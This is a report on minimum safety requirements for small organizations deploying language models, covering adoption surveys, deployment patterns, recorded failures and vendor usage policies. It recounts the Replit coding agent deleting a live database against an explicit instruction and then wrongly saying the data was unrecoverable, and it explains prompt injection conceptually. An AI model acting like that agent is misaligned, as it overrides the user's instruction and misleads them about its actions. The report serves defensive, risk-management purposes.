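# Minimum Safety Requirements for Small Organizations That Deploy Language Models

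## Small deployers and the idea of a minimum baseline

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Small firms, charities and public bodies use them to draft letters, summarise files and answer customers, and some now connect them to their email or their bank. Many of these organizations employ no security specialist or lawyer. What is the least they should have to do before using such a system, and who should decide?

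In this report, a small deployer is an organization with fewer than 250 staff that uses a language model under its own responsibility. A separate model vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, usually makes the model and sells access to it. Often another company, a chatbot supplier, builds a product on a vendor's model and sells that product to small deployers. European law gives the provider of an AI system and its deployer different duties, and a small organization is normally the deployer.

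The limit of 250 comes from the European Union, which classes a business with fewer than 10 staff as micro, one with 10 to 49 as small and one with 50 to 249 as medium. The formal definition also caps turnover or balance sheet. In the United States, the Small Business Administration sets a separate threshold for each industry, sometimes in employees and sometimes in annual receipts, so a manufacturer with 400 staff can count as small while a consultancy with 100 does not. Headcount gives a fair idea of how many people are available to look after a system, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the system can do, since a bookkeeping firm of eight may move more money in a week than a school of 200.

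### How many use language models, and for what

Estimates of how many businesses use language models depend heavily on what is counted. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) found that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023 according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, from the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu. Those figures exclude firms with fewer than ten staff and include image generation and speech recognition as well as language models. *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) cites narrower Eurostat figures, with 11.8% of enterprises using AI to analyse written language and 8.8% using it to generate written or spoken language.

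The European Central Bank paper *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports a far higher figure. In a December 2025 survey of 5,067 firms, about 70% reported some AI use. That includes the third of firms that chose the answer "very infrequent use or use in pilot projects". Only 7% reported significant use, a share that hardly varies with firm size.

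American figures are closer to Eurostat's. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the new wording, the national rate rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied.

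In all three surveys, use rises with size. The EU shares in the table come from The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide*, which draws on a European Commission report. The American shares come from charts of the Census data by Dror Poleg for the smallest firms and by Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, for the rest.

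| Share of firms using AI | Under 10 staff | 10 to 49 | 50 to 249 | 250 or more | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | no figure | 17.0% | 30.4% | 55.0% | The Brussels Times |
| Euro area, December 2025, trials included | about 60% | about 65% | about 75% | 87% | Ferrando and colleagues |
| US, August to October 2026 | about 20% (smallest firms) | 23.8% (20 to 49 staff) | 27.9% (50 to 99), 33.5% (100 to 249) | 40.7% | Poleg; Willison |

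The low figures are probably more informative for economists, because an owner who tried a chatbot twice has not changed how the firm works. For safety, the high figures matter too, because an employee at a firm that rarely uses AI can still disclose a client's file by pasting it into the wrong service once. All of these surveys are aimed at businesses, so they are little help with public bodies or charities.

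The most recent European evidence on what these tools are used for is a Eurobarometer poll of October 2026. EUbusiness reports in *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) that 42% of small, medium and mid-cap companies (mid-caps are the next size up) use AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign and assess work. Some of that software may not be AI. Customer service was the most common use, at 47% of the firms that use these tools (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026), or about a fifth of all firms polled. Only 2% of decisions were fully automated, and most users called their use limited and experimental.

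*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census working paper, covers firms of every size. Among those that used AI in a business function, 52% used it in sales and marketing. Workers mostly used generative AI for writing, analysing documents and looking things up. The paper also records workers using AI at firms that had never formally adopted it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 80% of AI users at small and medium firms brought their own tools to work. Both companies sell AI products and the figure is two years old, but it is plausible that the practice is common. Managers who have not asked their staff may therefore wrongly believe that nobody in the organization uses AI.

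### How a deployment is put together

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about a late parcel. The chatbot supplier's software puts a system prompt before the question. This is a standing set of instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and never offer a discount. The software also searches the shop's files for relevant passages, such as the returns policy, and attaches these retrieved documents. It then sends all of this to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, which is a function the software makes available to it, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to what it sent before, and calls the model again.

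An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as sending messages, making payments, deleting files or booking appointments, as well as write. A chatbot that can issue refunds is an agent, but one that can only look up parcels hardly qualifies.

Two faults recur in all such systems. The first is false output, a fluent but untrue statement, such as a returns period the shop has never offered. It can happen without an attacker, because the model generates wording that fits the preceding text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it is correct.

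Prompt injection occurs when someone with no right to instruct a model puts instructions in text it should treat only as data, and the model follows them. It works because the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the customer's message all reach the model as text, and no dependable barrier separates the instructions it should follow from the content it should treat as data.

*Artificial intelligence for small business*, a guide the Australian Cyber Security Centre produced with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business council, defines prompt injection more narrowly, as malicious instructions in "user inputs". That definition would miss an important route, because an agent that reads invoices can encounter malicious instructions in an invoice, and the person who wrote them may never have had an account on the system.

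The centre gives more helpful advice about the companies behind a chatbot. A chatbot supplier typically relies on other firms for the model, the infrastructure and the handling of data. A weakness at any of these firms can affect the shop, which may have a contract only with the supplier.

### Four patterns of use

A small deployer's options depend on the kind of deployment. In the simplest kind, staff use a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. The organization chooses the product, subscription and settings, and decides what staff may enter and who checks the output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that whether a provider uses customer data for training can depend on the settings or the type of subscription. The organization does not control the model itself or when the vendor changes it, but it has a natural safeguard because a staff member sees each answer before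 it is used.

A customer-facing chatbot removes that safeguard, because its answers reach customers before anyone at the shop has read them. It also takes messages from strangers, a few of whom have bad intentions. The shop still controls which documents the chatbot draws on, what customer data it can see, when it hands over to a person and whether it stays switched on. How much the shop can edit the system prompt, and whether it has any say over which vendor's model the chatbot uses, depends on the supplier's product.

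When an agent has authority to act, the deployer mainly controls its permissions: which accounts it can open, which actions it can take and up to what amount, and which actions need a person's approval first. CSET advises giving such a system access only to what is strictly necessary and limiting the range of its actions. The deployer cannot control what arrives in the inbox the agent reads, or be sure which permitted actions the model will choose, so the limits have to hold even when the model chooses badly.

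In the last pattern, the organization hosts an open-weight model itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The organization controls nearly everything, including the model version, where data stays, the logs and the filters. It also takes on the hosting, updates and access controls that a vendor would otherwise handle. For this reason, CSET suggests starting with cloud services, though it accepts that some data may justify running a model in-house. Self-hosting could easily leave an organization with no technical staff less safe, despite the added control. It can also be combined with the other patterns, since a self-hosted model can serve staff, answer customers or act as an agent.

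Three invented organizations will serve as examples:

- A charity of 12 gives its staff a hosted assistant that can see case notes about the people it helps.
- An online shop of 20 runs a customer chatbot that it buys from a supplier.
- A bookkeeping firm of 8 uses an agent that prepares and releases payments for its clients.

The charity and the bookkeeping firm show why size alone does little to determine which safety requirements a deployer needs. Both are tiny, but the charity has put confidential histories at risk and the bookkeeping firm other people's money, which many larger businesses never handle.

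### What belongs in a baseline

A baseline is the set of requirements a deployment should meet before it goes ahead. Good practice is anything worth doing beyond that. An organization that misses a baseline requirement should wait or choose a narrower use, but one that falls short only on good practice can deploy and improve over time. CSET does not consider it a failure for an organization to find that it isn't ready for AI, and points to early research in which small businesses gained from letting others adopt first.

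Statutes and vendor contracts are binding, and an insurer can make a payout depend on a condition, but most guides only give advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide ends with a checklist of nine statements for the owner to tick, and the guide itself creates no penalty for leaving them blank. A baseline has to draw on both binding and advisory sources, because a precaution can be essential without being required and a legal duty can do little for safety. It should also mark which of its requirements are binding.

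The baseline also has to be short. CSET observes that most general frameworks are presented as broadly applicable but implicitly assume an organization with abundant resources. It concedes that its own comprehensive guidance is probably burdensome for small firms, which may then forgo AI or adopt it without adequate protection. CSET's reduced list for small organizations is an improvement, but it still includes consulting their lawyers and testing the model under stressed conditions. The bookkeeping firm has no lawyers on staff and probably nobody who knows what testing under stressed conditions means.

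People tend to treat a short list of minimum requirements as all they need to do, and may stop thinking about safety once they have ticked every box. This is a real drawback, but an organization with nobody to read a long framework would probably otherwise have no list at all.

Three tests seem suitable for deciding which requirements belong in the minimum baseline. They are a working proposal, and each has a drawback.

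Each requirement in the baseline should address a recorded failure or a legal duty. Almost any precaution sounds sensible on its own, so without this test the list grows until it resembles the frameworks that small organizations cannot use. Because the test relies on recorded failures, the baseline will miss kinds of failure that have not yet happened, and somebody has to revise it as new cases come in.

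A non-specialist should be able to meet a baseline requirement at a known cost. In the Eurobarometer poll, 50% of companies named high investment costs as a barrier to using AI, and 48% named lack of expertise. Many small deployers will therefore skip a duty that calls for an engineer or an open-ended budget, or pretend to have met it. This test will exclude some effective controls. If such a control is indispensable, the supplier or the vendor has to provide it, and if neither does, the deployment fails the baseline.

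Finally, meeting the requirement should leave evidence that an outsider can check, whether a regulator, an insurer or a customer with a complaint. Otherwise careful and careless organizations look alike until something goes wrong. Paperwork can become a substitute for care, so the evidence should come from doing what is required, not from promising to do it. In the first item of the Australian checklist, for example, the owner affirms an understanding of the benefits and risks of AI, which no outsider could confirm or refute. In a later item, the owner confirms whether the business's data will be used to train AI models. A dated screenshot of the account settings, kept with the contract, would provide most of the evidence for that.

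## What has gone wrong when small organizations deploy language models

If each requirement in a baseline should address a recorded failure or a legal duty, the first step is to classify the failures. Five classes cover the known cases reasonably well: false or harmful statements, disclosure of data, mistaken or unauthorized actions, runaway or stolen usage, and unfair or unreviewed decisions about people. They overlap a little, since a thief with a stolen access key can both run up a bill and read private files. False statements and stolen usage are well documented at small firms, but the clearest cases of data disclosure and unfair decisions come from larger organizations.

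### False or harmful statements

The best-known case involves a large airline, Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

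*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the chatbot's reply as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is as responsible for it as for an ordinary page. Correct information elsewhere on the site did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to know which part of a website to believe. The company also relied on its contract terms but never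 produced them. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Either way, the fix would have been for somebody to compare the chatbot's answers about refunds with the refund page before customers saw them.

A German case is closer to a small deployer's situation. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers minor cosmetic treatments. The judgment does not give its headcount. By the company's account, an outside firm built its website chatbot and trained it only on the company's web pages and frequently asked questions. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in answer to two follow-up questions it named two more specialist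 titles, neither of which exists. The doctors had no specialist qualification, and the company's own material had never said they did.

A week later Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, demanded €260 in costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then had an instruction added to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter added to remove the word from answers. Aesthetify refused to sign or pay, and the association sued.

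The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. The judges regarded the chatbot as a technical tool for talking to customers and took the easy repair as proof that the company had enough control over it. It made no difference that nobody could trace how the chatbot arrived at an answer. In their view, a conscientious business would have foreseen the question, because patients care about it, and would have made the repair before launch. The company was also responsible for its contractor. The judges rejected the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but left open whether leading questions would change the result. Aesthetify owes the €260 and the costs of the case, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

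DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the ruling consistent with Moffatt. These are only two decisions, and the German one is not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The practical lesson still seems secure. The chatbot gave wrong answers even though its source documents were accurate, and an hour of asking it the questions customers were bound to ask would probably have exposed the fault.

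The Munich regional court's ruling against Google on 28 May 2026 transfers less easily to a small firm (LG München I, 2026). In January, people who searched for a German publisher's name together with the word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary above the search results. The summary stated that the publisher had a reputation for dubious practices and tied it to unrelated companies. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter, email and Google's online form, but a similar text still appeared eight days later.

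German courts normally hold a search engine liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. The Munich judges refused Google that protection because the overview answered in its own words, under its own headings, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land, 2026) explains that the judges also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims. The fact that readers could check the links did not help Google's case. The order is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, and Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

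Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. The Munich judgment alone does not support that conclusion, because it relies on Google's control of the algorithms, and an online shop controls no algorithms. The Hamm judgment supports it much better, because the power to change the instructions and filter the answers was enough to establish responsibility in that case. Vetrugno also counts a Frankfurt decision as part of the trend, but PPC Land notes that the summary in that case was not false and the claimant lost.

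False statements also cause losses when staff use an assistant themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a lawyer who, in 2025, filed a court document citing cases that an AI tool had invented. The lawyer lost the right to own and operate a law practice, which for a sole practitioner may mean the whole business. Someone saw the text before it was filed but did not check that the cited cases existed, which takes minutes for a short document.

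### Disclosure of data

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the agency had not approved. The spreadsheet contained details of 2,031 people in a programme for flood-affected homes, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. It held names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no bank details or identity-document numbers. The agency has found no evidence that a third party saw the data, and it considers the risk of misuse low.

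Most small deployers could not respond as this state agency did. It hired forensic analysts, worked with the state's cyber security office, notified the privacy commissioner and arranged support for the people affected. The agency has not said what this cost. A 12-person charity that made the same mistake with its case notes would have similar duties to the people in them, but would not have a cyber security office to call on.

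An independent review found weaknesses in governance, training and data security. Among other changes, the agency has since limited manual downloads from its core systems, issued guidance on AI tools and blocked uploads of personal information to them. The download limit is probably the most useful of these for a small organization, because it works even when a worker has not read the policy. Offering staff an approved assistant would also help by giving them less reason to use other tools.

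Customer chatbots have also led to privacy claims. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (Andrews) describes a study by the insurer Coalition of nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025. Chatbots featured in 5% of the web privacy claims, which is at most about ten cases. The claimants alleged that chatbot providers had intercepted their conversations without consent, and they relied mostly on a 1969 Florida wiretapping law. Lawyers have learned to reproduce these allegations with little effort, but the remedy the claimants propose is also easy to implement. They want an opening message that tells customers the conversation is being recorded.

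### Mistaken or unauthorized actions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the product would keep test and live databases separate.

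Lemkin had given the agent a clear instruction, but it was still able to delete the database. Limiting its permissions would have prevented the deletion even when it did not follow the instruction. He could have let the agent work on a copy of the database and kept a backup that it could not access.

Lemkin's case is evidence for the bookkeeping firm only by analogy, because he briefly lost data and no money. The firm's loss could be worse, since a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, unlike a database with a backup. The equivalent precaution would be to let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them.

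### Runaway or stolen usage

Vendors charge software customers by usage and identify them by an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can spend the owner's money. An agent stuck in a loop could also run up a bill, but the best-documented losses come from stolen keys.

In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a Brazilian named Lúcio says his family's tyre shop usually paid about $44 a month for Google Cloud. In 2021 he had created a key for the Google map on the shop's public website, and any visitor could read the key. In December 2025 he switched on Gemini, Google's language model, to build a small tool for sorting tyres. The old map key now worked for Gemini as well, but he didn't know this.

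On 10 June 2026 someone used it to make about 594,000 requests in two hours. Google charged the family's card $7,500, with another $6,500 pending. Its billing system raised the charging threshold four times in 31 minutes, and the charges stopped only when the card reached its limit. Lúcio was still seeking a refund days later.

Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports another such loss, of $82,314 in two days, at a company of three developers in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026) describes charges of about $6,000 in 40 minutes, and *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* (2026) describes a bill of about $19,000 that was still in dispute after two months. These are mostly the customers' own accounts, and people who got a quick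 refund have little reason to post. All of the cases involve Google, partly because of how its keys worked. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* found nearly 3,000 keys on public websites that had also gained access to Gemini. Google had told developers for more than a decade that such keys were not secret.

The simplest preventive step is to restrict each key to the one service it needs and to delete unused keys and test projects. Lúcio also wanted a hard spending cap, and complained that Google's budgets only send alerts. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports a case that supports his complaint. Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had set a budget of A$10. Overnight, an attacker found an old test application of his at a public address, and the bill eventually came to A$25,672.86. Google had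 automatically moved him to a tier with a higher limit during the attack. It appears to have waived the charge later.

Davies advises on AI for a living and had followed several recommended precautions, so it seems unreasonable to expect a tyre shop to do better unaided. Vendors are much better placed to prevent such attacks. According to Lúcio, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026, nine days after the attack on his family's account. That should stop attackers from using old map keys to access Gemini, but it would not necessarily have protected Davies.

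### Unfair or unreviewed decisions about people

The clearest case is an older one, involving recruitment software rather than a language model. In 2023 iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach online, paid $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission alleged that the company had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant had submitted the same application twice with different birth dates, and got an interview only with the more recent date.

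A language model that sorts applications could do similar harm without anyone writing such a rule, because it can pick up patterns from its training text. An employer can test for this with the applicant's method, by submitting the same application with a different age or name and comparing the results. The test needs to be repeated several times because a model's answers vary. A person should also read the applications that the model would reject.

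The evidence that small deployers have caused harm is weaker for this class than for the other four, perhaps because smaller companies rarely leave decisions entirely to software, as the Eurobarometer poll suggests. Requirements for decisions about people will therefore have to be based more on legal duties than on recorded failures.

### How often failures happen

Nobody knows how many small deployers suffer these failures each year. Stanford University's AI Index reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. That total covers everything from deepfakes to self-driving cars, at organizations of every size. It also depends on what journalists and volunteers noticed, so dividing it by the number of businesses using AI would give a nearly meaningless rate.

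Small cases are especially likely to go unrecorded, because a shop that refunds a customer after a wrong answer has no reason to tell anyone. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that draws on news reports. Its entry on the Aesthetify chatbot, *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), is dated to the ruling, which came 13 months after the false answers. If the company had signed the promise and paid €260, there would have been no ruling to report and probably no entry. The Air Canada case would also have gone unrecorded if Moffatt had accepted the airline's offer of a C$200 coupon.

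Reporting duties also skew which incidents get recorded. A public agency that leaks health records may have to notify a regulator, but a tyre shop whose API key is stolen has no similar duty. An incident database is therefore good evidence that a kind of failure occurs, but it is not a reliable guide to how common that failure is.

### Ranking failures by expected loss

A small deployer can still decide what to deal with first by estimating how often each kind of failure will happen in a year, multiplying that by the likely cost, and ranking the results. For the 20-person online shop, the figures might look like this. The frequencies and most of the costs are guesses, but the cost of a stolen key is close to the median of the five cases above.

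| Failure at the online shop | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that the shop honours with a refund | 10 | $60 | $600 |
| Thief runs up charges on a key from the shop's website | 1 in 50 | $18,000 | $360 |
| Chatbot issues refunds it should not (only if it has that power) | 1 in 10 | $3,000 | $300 |
| Chatbot discloses customers' data | 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $200 |
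| False claim that ends in court | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $100 |

The chatbot makes no decisions about hiring or credit, so these figures don't include unfair decisions. Based on them, the shop should first test the chatbot's answers about returns and refunds. The shop can eliminate $300 of expected loss at no cost by never letting the chatbot issue refunds.

The ranking is sensitive to the estimated probabilities. If the chance of a stolen key is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 50, the expected loss falls to $90 and that row drops from second place to last. The owner can at least see which estimate matters, and may find it quicker to restrict the key than to improve the estimate.

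Averages also obscure losses large enough to close an organization. The shop would survive ten wrong answers a year, but a single $18,000 bill in a bad month might close it. Any loss the organization could not survive deserves attention, wherever it ranks.

The table also leaves out losses to other people. This omission matters more for the charity than for the shop, because a leaked case note might cost the charity very little but do lasting damage to the person it describes. The charity should therefore put disclosure first even if its own expected loss is small.

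## What model vendors require and recommend

A small deployer looking for a list of precautions can start with its model's vendor. Vendors publish usage policies, which are part of the contract, and safety guides, which are only advice. A customer who breaks the usage policy can lose access to the model.

The two vendors with the most detailed rules have current policies that are weeks old. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Anthropic's is the fifth version since September 2023, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic emails customers when its policy changes and OpenAI has a sign-up form for updates, so someone in the organization needs to receive and read these messages.

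### OpenAI's binding rules

An honest shop or charity would never consider doing most of what OpenAI prohibits, such as weapons development and fraud, but it might not expect two of the rules.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, insurance and financial activities, without human review. In November 2025 the rule covered high-stakes "decisions". It now expressly includes transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests. The bookkeeping firm's agent therefore probably may not release wages on its own, because a missing payment would matter a great deal to the employee. It is less clear whether the rule covers paying a stationery wholesaler's invoice. The firm would do better to have a person approve both kinds of payment than to rely on the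 agent to distinguish between them.

The other rule covers tailored advice that requires a licence. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson on the 2025 version, quotes a ban on providing such advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI now bans building or offering AI tools that provide such advice without that involvement, which applies more directly to an organization with a chatbot on its website. A charity whose chatbot told tenants how to fight an eviction might need to involve a lawyer, depending on what local law reserves for lawyers.

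### What OpenAI advises

The advice comes mainly from two OpenAI guides, *Safety best practices* and *Production best practices*, written for developers who connect their own software to a model. The effort figures below are rough estimates and assume that the person doing the work already knows the software.

| OpenAI's advice | What the deployer does | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | Sends text to a free service that flags harmful content | A few hours of programming |
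| Adversarial testing | Asks ordinary questions, then tries to break the system | An afternoon, repeated after changes |
| Human review | Has a person check output before anyone uses it | A minute or more per output, indefinitely |
| Limits on input and output | Caps the length of messages and answers, or replaces free text with menus | Under an hour for caps, days for menus |
| User registration | Makes people log in | Days of programming, and some lost customers |
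| Reporting channel | Publishes a contact address and has a person read the messages | Minutes, then regular attention |
| User identifiers | Attaches a scrambled code for the user to each request | An hour or two of programming |
| Key expiry and rotation | Replaces each API key before it expires and revokes the old one | Under an hour per key, each time |
| Spending limit | Sets a hard monthly cap in the account | Minutes |

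The moderation tool is free, but it looks for harmful content and doesn't check facts. It would probably have passed the invented specialist titles in the Aesthetify case because they contained no offensive language.

OpenAI recommends capping the length of users' messages, partly to defend against prompt injection. That can help only a little, since OpenAI's own example of an injection is eight words long. A more useful suggestion in the same guide is to send the customer the best-matching support article instead of a newly written answer. An online shop that did this for refund questions might show the wrong article, but its chatbot could not invent a returns period.

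Human review takes the most staff time. Checking 100 chatbot answers a day at two minutes each would take more than three hours, and customers would no longer get immediate replies. Review is easier for the charity because its workers read each answer anyway. OpenAI advises giving reviewers easy access to the original material, so a worker checking a summary should have the case note open beside it.

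OpenAI "strongly" recommends an expiry date for every new project key, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime. The main risk is that a key expires before anyone has updated the chatbot, which then stops working. One reason to accept this risk is that some recent misuse attempts involved credentials stolen from business customers, and such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

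An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a key, but it would have done little to protect the Brazilian tyre shop, whose attacker needed only two hours. A hard spending limit is a much better defence. On OpenAI's platform, it stops the affected traffic once recorded spending reaches the limit. OpenAI also raises each customer's approved usage limit automatically as usage grows, so a deployer that never sets its own cap may have less protection each year. However, a cap can also shut off the chatbot in a busy month.

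### How a vendor cuts off access

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model.

OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that organizations send an identifier for each user. Identifiers let OpenAI block one abusive person without blocking the organization's other users. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and the deployer has to stop the blocked person from opening another account. A shop that sends no identifiers could lose its chatbot because of one user's messages. This risk is small at present, because OpenAI describes these blocks as aimed at suspicious biological or chemical activity, which a shop's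 chatbot rarely encounters.

The seven days are useful only if somebody reads the warning. If a freelance developer set up the account and has since left, the email may reach nobody at the organization.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to restrict or end access if it learned of a violation. Rijo points out that it may now act if it suspects one, though it has also added warnings and partial limits as possible responses. A single refused answer does not by itself indicate a violation.

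OpenAI lets customers appeal a suspension, but an appeal takes time. The shop could have a person answer its customers for a week. The bookkeeping firm might find out about a suspension on payday, so it needs a way to make payments without the agent.

### Anthropic's prohibitions and high-risk rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* opens with 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to everyone. Several cover things an ordinary business might do. Customers may not produce fake reviews, run bots that claim to be human, or score people's trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent. They also may not misuse private information, such as health data, or collect it without permission. This matters to the charity because its case notes probably contain such information.

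The ban on tracking people without consent extends to data an organization already holds. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ban therefore covers searching old logs or chats to follow particular individuals. A manager would need an employee's consent to have Claude reconstruct that employee's movements from stored messages.

Stricter requirements apply when Claude makes a recommendation about a person in any of 11 high-risk areas. These are law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence where the law requires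 one, and remains responsible for the result. The deployer must also tell the individual that AI was involved, but need not name Claude.

Anthropic excludes general information, internal drafting and summarising, and applying a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgement to make about the individual. Where the law permits, it also waives human review for a few decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for partial approvals.

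The charity can therefore summarise case notes without triggering these requirements. But if its assistant recommends which families should receive an essential service, a qualified worker must review each recommendation and the families must know that AI contributed to it.

For the bookkeeping firm, the choice of vendor changes which task needs a reviewer. Anthropic's finance category covers personalized investment recommendations, advice on an individual's own taxes and preparing a tax return for someone to sign, but it does not mention releasing payments. An agent built on Claude would therefore need a qualified reviewer for a client's personal tax return, but apparently not for the client's payroll. OpenAI's rules probably do require human review for payroll, though the risk of a misdirected payment is the same with either model.

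### The business-to-business exemption

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing output, not to business-to-business interactions. They covered a chatbot giving legal advice to the public, for example, but not a contract-analysis tool that one company supplied to another. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), part of an archive of online terms, preserves the phrase "specific consumer-facing use cases" from the policy of that period.

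The November 2026 policy no longer contains the phrase. The test is now whether the output advises an individual or helps decide something about one. An employer that used Claude to rank job applicants could previously have argued that no consumer saw the ranking. That argument looks much weaker now that Anthropic expressly lists screening, ranking and rejecting candidates.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, and Cornelißen reports that Anthropic says the duties themselves are unchanged. Anthropic may always have applied the rules this way, but a small deployer that has been relying on the 2025 exemption should check again whether the exemption still covers it.

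### Rules for chatbots, agents and staff accounts

Anthropic requires every chatbot or agent that communicates directly with outside users to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. This is perhaps the easiest requirement to meet in either vendor's policy, because one sentence in the chat window satisfies it and a screenshot can document compliance. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit deceit and impersonation but do not explicitly require this disclosure. Anthropic sets additional rules for products that serve minors.

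Anthropic also makes customers responsible for keeping their agents within the policy, including what the agents do through browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen concludes from this that a deployer cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the agent acted on its own initiative. The tribunal in the Air Canada case and the court in the Aesthetify case took much the same view of chatbots.

The type of account affects which terms apply. Anthropic has separate terms for individual and commercial plans, and its agreement on processing personal data is for commercial customers. If a charity worker pastes a case note into a personal account, the protections for the charity's own account will probably not cover the note.

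### Google, Microsoft and open-weight models

Anthropic's policy expressly covers customers who use Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, including Google and Microsoft.

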